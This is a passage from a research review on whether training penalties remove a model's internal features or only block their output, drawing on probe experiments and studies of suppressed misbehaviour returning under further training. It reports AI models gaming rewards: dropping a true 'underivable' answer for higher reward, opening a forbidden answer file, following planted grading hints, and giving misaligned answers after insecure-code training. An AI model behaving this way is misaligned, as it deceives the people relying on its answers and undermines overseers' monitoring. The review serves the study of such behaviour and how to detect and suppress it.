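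They measured how well output B still detected feature B with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a random input with B scores higher than a random input without B, counting a tie as half. If two inputs with B score 0.6 and 0.2, and two without it score 0.3 and 0.1, three of the four pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.75. Perfect detection gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Dividing every score by 17 leaves the AUROC unchanged because the order stays the same, but setting every score to zero makes all pairs tie and gives 0.5.

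### Penalizing B with the encoder fixed

The first experiment froze the encoder, so the penalty could change only the output layer, and h kept all its information. Across 30 networks, the average AUROC of output B fell from 0.853 to 0.504 because the Adam optimizer pushed the score down until ReLU clipped almost every output to zero. Dividing the output by 17 would not have changed the AUROC.

Resetting B's bias to its value from before the penalty raised the AUROC to 0.820. Resetting only B's weights raised it to 0.557, so the bias accounted for most of the block. In a larger set of 100 networks, at a threshold that gave about 1% false alarms, the repaired output caught only 35.5% of the inputs with B. Some errors were unavoidable because A and B point in opposite directions along the same line. An input with A at 0.6 and B at 0.3 produces the same hidden state as one with only A at 0.3,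 so no output layer can tell them apart.

Samanta and colleagues tried a second repair, replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which turns a hidden negative score into a positive one. On inputs with B, the two repairs performed about equally well, with mean squared error falling from 0.397 to 0.229 with the absolute value and to 0.223 with the bias. On inputs without B, the error was 0.912 with the absolute value and 0.0014 with the bias. B's score is further below zero when only A is present than when only B is present, so the absolute value gives a larger output for A than for B. The absolute value's AUROC was 0.159, much worse than guessing, although it would have seemed to recover the feature in a test that used only inputs with B.

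### Penalizing B with the encoder free to change

Samanta and colleagues then let the encoder train during the penalty, at different fractions of the output layer's learning rate. At 1% of that rate, the length of B's column shrank from 0.2 to 0.16, and a linear probe on h detected B with an AUROC of 0.806, down from 0.867. At 10%, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.528. At the full rate, the column's length fell to 0.002 and the probe's AUROC to 0.511, and resetting the bias left output B at 0.501. How much of the feature survived the penalty therefore depended on how fast the encoder could change.

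To find out which part of the loss weakened B, they took the 30 networks that had received the penalty with a frozen encoder, unfroze the encoder, and trained each network for another 5,000 steps in three ways. The table gives the results, with AUROC for the probes. The tree probe combines many small decision trees, so it can pick up nonlinear patterns. The last column repeats the tree probe after adding random noise to the hidden state, at 10% of the state's typical size.

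| Further training | Length of B's column | Linear probe | Tree probe | Tree probe with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 0.867 | 0.931 | 0.915 |
| Other 15 outputs, B sometimes present | 0.0025 | 0.508 | 0.718 | 0.506 |
| Other 15 outputs, B always absent | 0.200 | 0.702 | 0.927 | 0.915 |
| Output B only | 0.176 | 0.882 | 0.944 | 0.923 |

With the loss on output B switched off, training the other outputs erased B's column almost completely. Training only output B, with its penalty, left B slightly easier to read than before. Part of this difference may come from ReLU, which passes no gradient back from an output it has clipped to zero.

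B was harmful to the other outputs because it was independent of them. Suppose a retained output reads B's contribution v with weight c. Whenever B is present, it shifts that output by c·v·x_B, which says nothing about the feature the output is supposed to reproduce. The output's bias can cancel the average shift but not the variation, so the squared error grows by

c²v²σ²

where σ² is the variance of x_B. The gradient of this term is proportional to v, so gradient descent shrinks v by a constant fraction at each step. Samanta and colleagues prove the general version for many outputs, assuming that the rest of the network stays fixed. The proof also covers the exception that a contribution in a direction no retained output reads has no cost and doesn't shrink.

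Before the penalty, B's own reconstruction error opposed this pressure. With the encoder unfrozen and no penalty, B's column grew to an average length of 0.34. The penalty silenced the one output that needed B, and the losses on the other outputs then removed most of B from the hidden state.

The tree probe still reached an AUROC of 0.718 after this, so some information about B remained. A likely explanation is that about a fifth of inputs (0.9¹⁵ ≈ 21%) contain none of the other 15 features. In those inputs, the hidden state is exactly zero without B and very slightly different from zero with it, and a decision tree can separate the two however small the difference is. If those were the only inputs where the probe could detect B, its AUROC would be about 0.68. This would also explain why a little noise lowered the AUROC to 0.506.

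### Conditions for survival

A feature can't weaken in a layer whose inputs and weights don't change, but it can weaken in later layers that are still trainable. In a version of the network with an extra trainable layer between the frozen encoder and the output, resetting B's bias after the penalty raised the AUROC only from 0.509 to 0.538. Resetting both the bias and the output weights raised it to 0.688, below the 0.787 measured before the penalty, because the extra layer had changed too.

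If earlier layers can change, whether the feature survives depends partly on how it affects the retained outputs. In Samanta and colleagues' experiments, the feature eroded when it disturbed those outputs and kept its full length when it never appeared in the training inputs for those outputs. They did not test a feature that the retained outputs need, but the reconstruction loss would reward keeping at least part of it, as they note for correlated features.

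The erosion of B weakens one argument for the blocking view, which is that nothing in the objective pushes the model to remove a feature with no other uses. Here, the losses on the other outputs did push the model to remove B. That pressure continues after the penalized output is silenced, so the feature can keep eroding even as the penalty's signal fades.

The length and speed of training also matter. Under the conditions of the proof, the harmful part of the contribution decays exponentially, so much more of it remains after a short run than after a long one. The output-layer block also takes time to form. With the encoder frozen and a learning rate ten times smaller, output B still caught 23% of the inputs with B after 5,000 steps, compared with 0.7% at the normal rate.

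The activation function also determines how much of the feature stays visible in the output. Samanta and colleagues repeated the frozen-encoder experiment with GELU, a smooth function that, unlike ReLU, doesn't clip all negative numbers to zero. The typical size of output B fell from 0.136 to 0.007, but it still ranked the inputs almost as well as before, with its AUROC going from 0.853 to 0.851. A softmax resembles GELU more than ReLU because no probability reaches zero. If a penalized answer has a probability of 0.0001 with the hint and 0.00001 without it, you can still tell from the model's probabilities whether the hint was present, even if the answer hardly ever appears in a sample.

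### What does not carry over to language models

The penalty on output B is a squared error on every input, whereas a policy gradient penalizes only what the model samples. The penalty also doesn't move probability to other outputs. With the encoder fixed, the other 15 outputs train exactly as they would without it, so there is no squeezing effect. B is independent of every other feature by design, which is rare for features of text. A hidden state with thousands of entries may have directions that the retained outputs don't use, although a language model also has far more features to fit in.

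Samanta and colleagues ran a softmax experiment on a two-layer transformer with a 32-token vocabulary. They froze everything except the output layer and penalized the probability of a token B. Probes on the first layer averaged 97.6% accuracy, but freezing that layer guaranteed its features would survive. Raising B's bias increased its probability from 0.0031 to 0.0035. They point out that this increase isn't evidence of recovery either, since raising a token's bias always raises its probability.

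### How to read a probe result

Researchers can look for a silenced feature with a frozen probe, which was trained before the penalties, or with a new probe trained on the penalized model. A frozen probe tests whether the feature is still encoded in the old way, and a new one tests whether that kind of probe can find it at all. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, arrange such tests in levels, starting with the original probe, then a new linear probe, then a nonlinear one, and then other layers. The table shows how to read the results at a single layer.

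| Frozen linear probe | New linear probe | New nonlinear probe | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Works | The feature's encoding has hardly moved |
| Fails | Works | Works | The encoding has shifted or rotated |
| Fails | Fails | Works | The feature is very faint or no longer linear |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The feature is gone from this layer, or these probes can't read it |

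A frozen probe can fail on one measure and pass on another. Shifting all its scores by the same amount can lower its accuracy but not its AUROC. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) found that training a model against a probe lowered the probe's AUROC only slightly, and suggests that the scores shrank but kept their order. AUROC can miss the early stages of erosion because it doesn't fall until the two groups of scores start to overlap, even if they have already moved closer together.

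The result in the third row of the table can occur even if the feature has not weakened. Suppose two activations are (1, 1) or (−1, −1) when a feature is present and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) when it is absent. Each activation averages zero in both cases, so no weighted sum separates them, but their product is always 1 with the feature and −1 without it. Fel and colleagues found a similar pattern in an image model after applying a method that erases linearly readable information about a property. A new linear probe at that layer had an AUROC of 0.59 for the background of a photo, while a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98. Linear probes could read the background again two layers later, so the model had kept the information and later layers had returned it to a linear form.

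A successful probe result needs controls. A flexible probe may work out a property itself from other information in the hidden state, so it has to beat the same kind of probe on the original model and on an untrained network. The inputs should also not reveal the answer. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, probed models that had to track objects as they moved between boxes. The probes read an object's original location with 54% to 87% accuracy, but its current location with only 0% to 29%. They mostly recovered text from the prompt, not the result of tracking the object.

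Even with good controls, a decodable feature may have no effect on the output. In another experiment by Fel and colleagues, an image classifier had to distinguish land birds from water birds, and in its training photos every land bird appeared on land and every water bird on water. The classifier learned to use the background, and its accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background was 51.6%. Penalizing the output's dependence on the background during training raised this to at least 93%. In several of these runs, a probe could still read the background with an AUROC near 1, even though the classifier relied on it much less.

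When a model answers wrongly but a probe of its hidden state h gets the answer right, the information may still have reached the logits. In an example from Ravulapalli and Chadha, the hidden state is 0 or 1, and the two logits are 0 and the hidden value minus 2. The second logit is always lower, so the model always gives the first answer. A probe of the hidden state gets every case right, but so would a probe of the logits, because the second logit is −2 when the hidden value is 0 and −1 when it is 1. For penalized outputs, it is therefore worth testing whether the logits still carry the feature before looking for a block inside the network.

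A stronger test of whether a model uses a feature is to change the feature and see whether the output changes. Ravulapalli and Chadha did this with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model that had to recall which item belonged to which name. When they moved the hidden state towards the answer the probe had read, the model corrected 67% of its errors. Moving it the same distance towards a wrong answer corrected 8%. They caution that this shows the model can respond to the direction, not that it normally uses it.

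A failed probe also leaves open whether the feature is readable in another layer, at another token or with more training data. And a successful frozen probe proves little if training hardly changed the model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes four models trained only with reinforcement learning, whose activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the originals. The old probes' AUROC changed by at most 0.002. The paper leaves these models out of its analysis because they changed too little to test whether probes survive change.

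### Probes on language models after reinforcement learning

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, provide the closest test of the blocking view. They used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on logic puzzles that list facts and rules and ask whether a goal follows from them. The model received a fixed reward for answering "derivable" without proof, but was rewarded for "underivable" only if it also correctly listed everything that does follow. When the reward for "underivable" was too low given how often the model got the list right, "derivable" had a higher average reward, and the model stopped saying "underivable" even when it was true. Failed attempts at the "underivable" answer received negative updates, but successful ones could still receive positive updates.

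Before the reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a linear probe to distinguish derivable from underivable puzzles. They then applied it unchanged to ten models that had given up the honest answer on at least 80% of the underivable puzzles. The probe's AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.99, but at its original threshold it classified 55% to 98% of the underivable puzzles as derivable, the same mistake the models now made. In the models that stayed honest, its accuracy at that threshold was still 91% to 99.6%.

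The puzzles make a good control because each underivable one differs from a derivable one by a single element of one rule, so the probe can't rely on length or the number of facts. The hidden states changed, since the scores of underivable puzzles moved towards those of derivable ones. This resembles a shift that occurs only where the feature is present, which brings the two groups closer together without merging them. Bottman and Oblomkov conclude that the models still represented the truth. The probe supports this for one token position, but doesn't show whether anything in the models used the distinction. Training also continued to reward valid proofs on derivable puzzles, so the models may have kept the feature because they still needed to work out what follows from the rules.

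Fel and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO on a number puzzle whose answer was in a file the model had been told not to open. Under ordinary GRPO, the share of attempts that opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. In other runs, they added an explicit penalty that lowered each attempt's reward according to a probe's score for opening the file. This nearly eliminated the behaviour, and the model solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles honestly.

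They compared two ways of applying the penalty. In the first, the probe's score only lowered the reward, so the update reached the network through the output probabilities, as any negative update does. In the second, training also pushed the activations directly in the direction that lowered the score. After 150 updates, the original probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) had fallen from 98% to between 87% and 90% with the first method and to 57% with the second. A new linear probe reached 97% to 98% in every case.

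An experiment on harmful answers gave the same pattern. Training Mistral-7B with a basic policy-gradient method and a reward based on a harmfulness score cut its score on a benchmark of harmful requests from 0.70 to 0.01, but the original probe's AUROC for harmful text fell only from 0.87 to 0.84. DPO reduced the harm score to 0.25 and left the probe's AUROC at 0.86. When the training objective also targeted the activations directly, the original probe's AUROC fell to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, while new linear probes still reached 0.84 to 0.86. After 400 updates, the original probe's AUROC was 0.30 on Mistral, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones, while new linear probes still reached 0.83 to 0.87. Nonlinear probes scored only 0.02 to 0.04 higher.

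These results favour the blocking view for penalties on outputs, but both experiments ran the probes on text that other models had written, or that the model had written before training. They therefore show that the penalized model still recognizes a forbidden step or a harmful answer when it reads one, but not that it still forms the plan to produce one. Recognizing harm is also useful for refusing, so we would expect the remaining outputs to preserve that feature.

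*Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) comes closer to testing the content of the silenced outputs. Its linear probes could often predict answers that a model gave only after a jailbreak, and sometimes probes trained on the model's pre-alignment version could too. But alignment usually combines several training methods, so we can't attribute the survival of this information to how penalties work.

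The language-model runs with explicit penalties were also short. Samanta and colleagues needed thousands of steps to erase a feature in a tiny network, while Bottman and Oblomkov trained for at most 200 and Fel and colleagues for 400 or fewer. The longest GRPO run with probe measurements trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on coding for 2,400 steps. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested the model's ability to recall which item belonged to which name, a skill that the training neither rewarded nor penalized directly. The model's own accuracy on long lists fell from 59% to 51%. The accuracy of a frozen probe fell from 86.4% to 71.4%, about twice the drop for probes retrained at each checkpoint, which fell to 79.2%. Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that this gap doesn't separate a change in the encoding from a loss of information. Another measurement in the same paper showed no clear trend in the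 retrained probes.

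## Whether the behaviour returns when training continues

Researchers can also test for a silenced feature without a probe by training the penalized model further and checking whether the output returns. A fast return is evidence that the penalty blocked the feature's effect on the output without removing the feature, because the model would take longer to relearn a removed feature.

When a behaviour returns quickly, this is weaker evidence than it seems that the model had retained it, because a related capability can have the same effect. In *Reinforcement Unlearning* (2023), an agent did well in a grid world it had never encountered because it had learned to navigate similar ones. Some models also learn a behaviour quickly from scratch, in which case its return reflects the new training data rather than anything left over from before.

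Ruling out these explanations requires a control model that never had the behaviour and receives the same further training. *UNO* (2025) compared image generators that had unlearned one class of images with a generator trained from scratch without that class. Each model then received 20 examples of the class and 50 updates. Afterwards, every unlearned model produced fewer images of the forgotten class than the control on handwritten digits, but more on celebrity faces. Only the faces result suggests that the unlearned models retained information about the class.

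Whether the behaviour returns also depends on the data used for further training. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) tested three unlearning methods and found that training on text with a similar sentence structure brought back more of the forgotten content than training on text about the same topic. A behaviour that does not return after training on one dataset might therefore return after training on another.

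### Two models that misbehave by design

*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of stopping misbehaviour that the researchers had first trained into models. For the first behaviour, they trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B on 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In 80% of the prompts, a planted hint named a wrong option, for example in fake grading code or in a claim by an unnamed professor. The training responses mentioned the hint partway through their reasoning and then gave its answer.

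For the second behaviour, they fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on 6,000 coding answers with hidden security flaws. Betley and others had found that such training also makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. After the fine-tuning, a judge model rated 29.5% of GPT-OSS-20B's answers to eight open-ended prompts as misaligned.

To suppress the hint-following, He and colleagues used 1,000 new questions with hints and compared these methods:

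- Supervised fine-tuning uses examples of correct reasoning that ignores the hint.
- Gradient ascent lowers the probability of the cheating responses directly, while ordinary training on questions without hints protects the model's other answers.
- GRPO samples four responses per question and gives +1 for the true answer and −1 for the planted one.
- PEARL (prefix-expanded adversarial reinforcement learning), their own method, is a version of GRPO that also starts from partly failed responses.
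- Prefix-SFT uses similar partly failed responses but trains the model to imitate a fixed correction.

All methods used the same number of prompts and updates, but PEARL sampled up to three times as many responses as GRPO. The table gives accuracy on 200 test questions without hints. The exploit rate is the share of correctly answered questions on which the model switches to the planted answer when the hint is added.

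| | GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy | GPT-OSS-20B, exploit rate | Qwen3-4B, accuracy | Qwen3-4B, exploit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.5% | 26.1% | 53.8% | 19.8% |
| Cheating model | 45.5% | 70.3% | 46.8% | 71.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.2% | 5.9% | 47.4% | 3.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 56.8% | 44.7% | 39.5% | 0.6% |
| Prefix-SFT | 56.8% | 8.4% | 47.0% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 56.1% | 6.6% | 25.1% | 74.8% |
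| GRPO after brief supervised training | 56.0% | 7.2% | 40.8% | 1.3% |
| PEARL | 58.7% | 2.0% | 49.7% | 1.6% |

On GPT-OSS-20B, the exploit rate is measured only on the 110 to 120 questions that the model answers correctly without a hint, so PEARL's 2.0% is about two questions and GRPO's 6.6% is about seven. The original models followed hints on a fifth to a quarter of such questions, so the cheating comes partly from a tendency they already had.

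A low exploit rate can also mean that the model is broken. After gradient ascent, Qwen3-4B answered only 0.7% of the questions with hints correctly, and He and colleagues report that this method made responses less coherent.

### Why GRPO failed on the smaller model

GRPO alone left Qwen3-4B's exploit rate at 74.8%. He et al. explain that if all four responses in a group choose the planted answer, there is no contrast between them to provide a training signal. Brief supervised training beforehand made some responses correct, and GRPO then lowered the exploit rate to 1.3%.

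With no signal, the model would have stayed as it was, but its accuracy fell from 46.8% to 25.1% without hints and from 9.7% to 1.3% with them. The reward scheme probably explains the drop. Any response that chose neither the true nor the planted answer received −0.2. In a group with rewards of −1, −1, −1 and −0.2, the advantages are −0.58 three times and +1.73. They are the same if the −0.2 is replaced by +1 for a correct answer, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference. In a group without a correct answer, GRPO therefore reinforced a different wrong answer as strongly as it would have reinforced a correct one.

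A lack of contrast also doesn't explain why GRPO worked much better on GPT-OSS-20B than on Qwen3-4B. The cheating version of GPT-OSS-20B answered 14.0% of the questions with hints correctly. If every question had the same chance of success, about 45% of its groups of four answers would contain a correct one, compared with 34% for Qwen3-4B, a modest gap for such different outcomes.

PEARL leaves out responses that chose neither answer and skips groups with equal rewards. It reached 1.6% on Qwen3-4B without prior supervised training, but it changed both the reward and the starting points. Running GRPO with PEARL's reward rule would show which change mattered.

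### Training from partly failed responses

As a model improves, on-policy training corrects it less, because rarer outputs contribute less to the training signal. Suppose a model now cites the hint in only 0.1% of its responses, but still picks the planted answer 90% of the time after citing it. The exploit rate is 0.09%, and the choice that follows the citation gets almost no training. If later training raises the chance of citing the hint to 30%, the exploit rate rises to 27%. If the model had learned to recover after a citation, picking the planted answer only 10% of the time, the rate would be 3%.

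PEARL trains the model to make this recovery. He et al. sampled 50 responses per question from the cheating model and kept those that chose the planted answer. During training, they cut these responses off at random points within the first 256 tokens and let the current model continue. Each question has three starting points, the plain prompt and two partial responses, with four samples from each. PEARL computes advantages separately for each starting point and updates the model only on its own continuations. The model is therefore penalised for its own choices in situations it would rarely reach by itself.

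The partial responses alone don't explain the result, since Prefix-SFT also uses them and its effect lasted no longer than that of supervised fine-tuning in the hint experiment on GPT-OSS-20B.

### How much of the cheating came back

He et al. continued training on either the original cheating examples or 6,000 non-cheating solutions to mathematics and coding problems. The table gives the exploit rate for GPT-OSS-20B.

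| | Before | 500 cheating examples | 2,000 cheating examples | 6,000 reasoning examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| Prefix-SFT | 8.4% | 9.5% | 35.4% | not reported |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

The 2,000 cheating examples amount to about 16 updates, whereas teaching the original model to cheat took about 190. The behaviour therefore seems to return quickly, but to judge this we would need to know the original model's exploit rate after the same 16 updates. An earlier draft, *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*, plots a curve labelled "Base" for this experiment, but the later paper's table of return rates omits it. The original model's exploit rate was 26.1% before any of this training, so PEARL's 21.8% is still lower.

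The original model's tendency to follow hints could explain the rise after the reasoning examples, if the new training weakened the suppression. The rise can't be due to fast relearning, because those examples contain no cheating to learn from.

On Qwen3-4B, the reasoning examples lowered the exploit rate from 74.8% to 5.2% in the model where GRPO had failed to suppress the cheating. The models suppressed with supervised fine-tuning and PEARL ended at 4.5% and 4.0%. These low final rates are little evidence of how durable the other two methods are, because the reasoning examples removed most of the cheating even in the GRPO model.

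Plain supervised fine-tuning was more durable than PEARL in one case, on Qwen3-4B. Both models had an exploit rate of about 7.5% after 500 cheating examples, but after 2,000 the supervised model's rate was much lower than PEARL's. He et al. attribute this to training data that directly targeted the hint. The data for GPT-OSS-20B also directly targeted the hint, but supervised fine-tuning did not outlast PEARL on that model.

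### A control for the insecure-code model

The experiment with insecure code does include a control, the original GPT-OSS-20B, which had not been trained on this code before the test. He et al. had trained the other models on the code, then suppressed the misalignment using 500 general safety prompts. GRPO and PEARL began with brief supervised training. The table gives the share of misaligned answers after further training on the same code, averaged over three runs.

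| | Before | 2,000 examples | 6,000 examples | 18,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.5% | 13.3% | 19.1% | 26.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.8% | 7.2% | 10.5% | 14.8% |
| Prefix-SFT | 1.6% | 5.1% | 8.9% | 12.5% |
| GRPO | 3.2% | 4.3% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| PEARL | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.7% |

All four suppressed models became misaligned more slowly than the control, a model that had never been misaligned. The supervised model's rise from 3.8% to 14.8% need not mean that a hidden trait resurfaced, because training on insecure code produced more misalignment than this in the control.

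The comparison doesn't show that the misaligned features were gone, because the original model had not received the safety training. That training might slow the spread of misalignment in any model and so hide the effect of leftover features. A better control would be the original model after the same safety training, without the first round of training on insecure code.

In a comparison without prior supervised training, GRPO and PEARL both sampled 24 responses per prompt. After 18,000 examples, misalignment reached 1.5% with GRPO (12 of 800 answers) and 0.12% with PEARL (one answer), so sampling more responses does not fully explain PEARL's advantage. PEARL's reward came from the same judge model that measured misalignment, so He and colleagues repeated the test with three other judges. With all of them, PEARL stayed at or below 0.5% after 18,000 examples. Training on the reasoning examples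 did not bring the misalignment back for any method.

### Refusals lost to mathematics training

In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral and Qwen2.5 models with GRPO to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems. The models refused less as fine-tuning went on, and refusals dropped more sharply for Mistral. In a wider test on five models, safety fell as the output distribution moved away from its starting point, and larger models lost less safety.

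They also developed a more durable variant of GRPO. It maximizes the lowest average reward that any policy within a given KL distance of the current one could have. This replaces the average reward with

−λ log E[ exp(−r / λ) ]

where r is the reward of a sampled response, E is the average over the policy's samples and λ is a constant. Low-reward responses count for more when λ is small, and the method turns into GRPO when λ is very large. With λ = 0.2 and advantages of 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3, the responses get weights of about 0.17, 0.13, 0.01 and −0.32. The penalty falls almost entirely on the worst response.

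Models trained with the variant lost their refusals more slowly than models trained with GRPO, and the mathematics training worked just as well. After training, Mistral's accuracy on the problems was 56.2% with the variant and 55.5% with GRPO.

The mathematics problems can't have taught the models to answer harmful requests, so that ability must have survived the penalties. But because it overlaps heavily with the ability to answer any question, its survival doesn't show that a feature specific to harmful answers remained.

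Further training can also push accuracy below its original level instead of only undoing earlier gains. Sabbaghi and colleagues used GRPO to raise a mathematics model's accuracy from 56.6% to 73.0%, and then fine-tuned it on code. Its accuracy fell to 42.3%, compared with 64.5% for the variant with λ = 2.

### What return rates can say about features

A slow return doesn't show that a feature is gone, because a more strongly blocked output also takes longer to come back. The 6,000 reasoning examples roughly doubled the odds of following a hint on GPT-OSS-20B, whether the model had received supervised fine-tuning, GRPO or PEARL. PEARL's rate stayed lowest because it started lowest. We would expect this similar shift in logits across the three models if PEARL had only pushed the planted answer's logit further down. The 2,000 cheating examples multiplied the odds by about 8 for GRPO and 14 for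 PEARL, so PEARL's advantage there also came from its starting point. These comparisons are rough, since each rate is an average over questions with different odds.

Return rates also don't show where in the model the change occurred, because a block in the output layer, a block in the middle layers and a weakened feature could all give the same curve. He and colleagues looked for traces of the cheating in the written reasoning, using 30 questions with hints. Among responses with a correct final answer, the share whose reasoning still pointed to the planted answer fell from 33% in the cheating model to at most 7% after suppression. The cheating models answered only 10% to 14% of such questions correctly, so the 33% may be a single response out of three. The check covers only what the models wrote, and a model can represent a hint in its hidden states without mentioning it.
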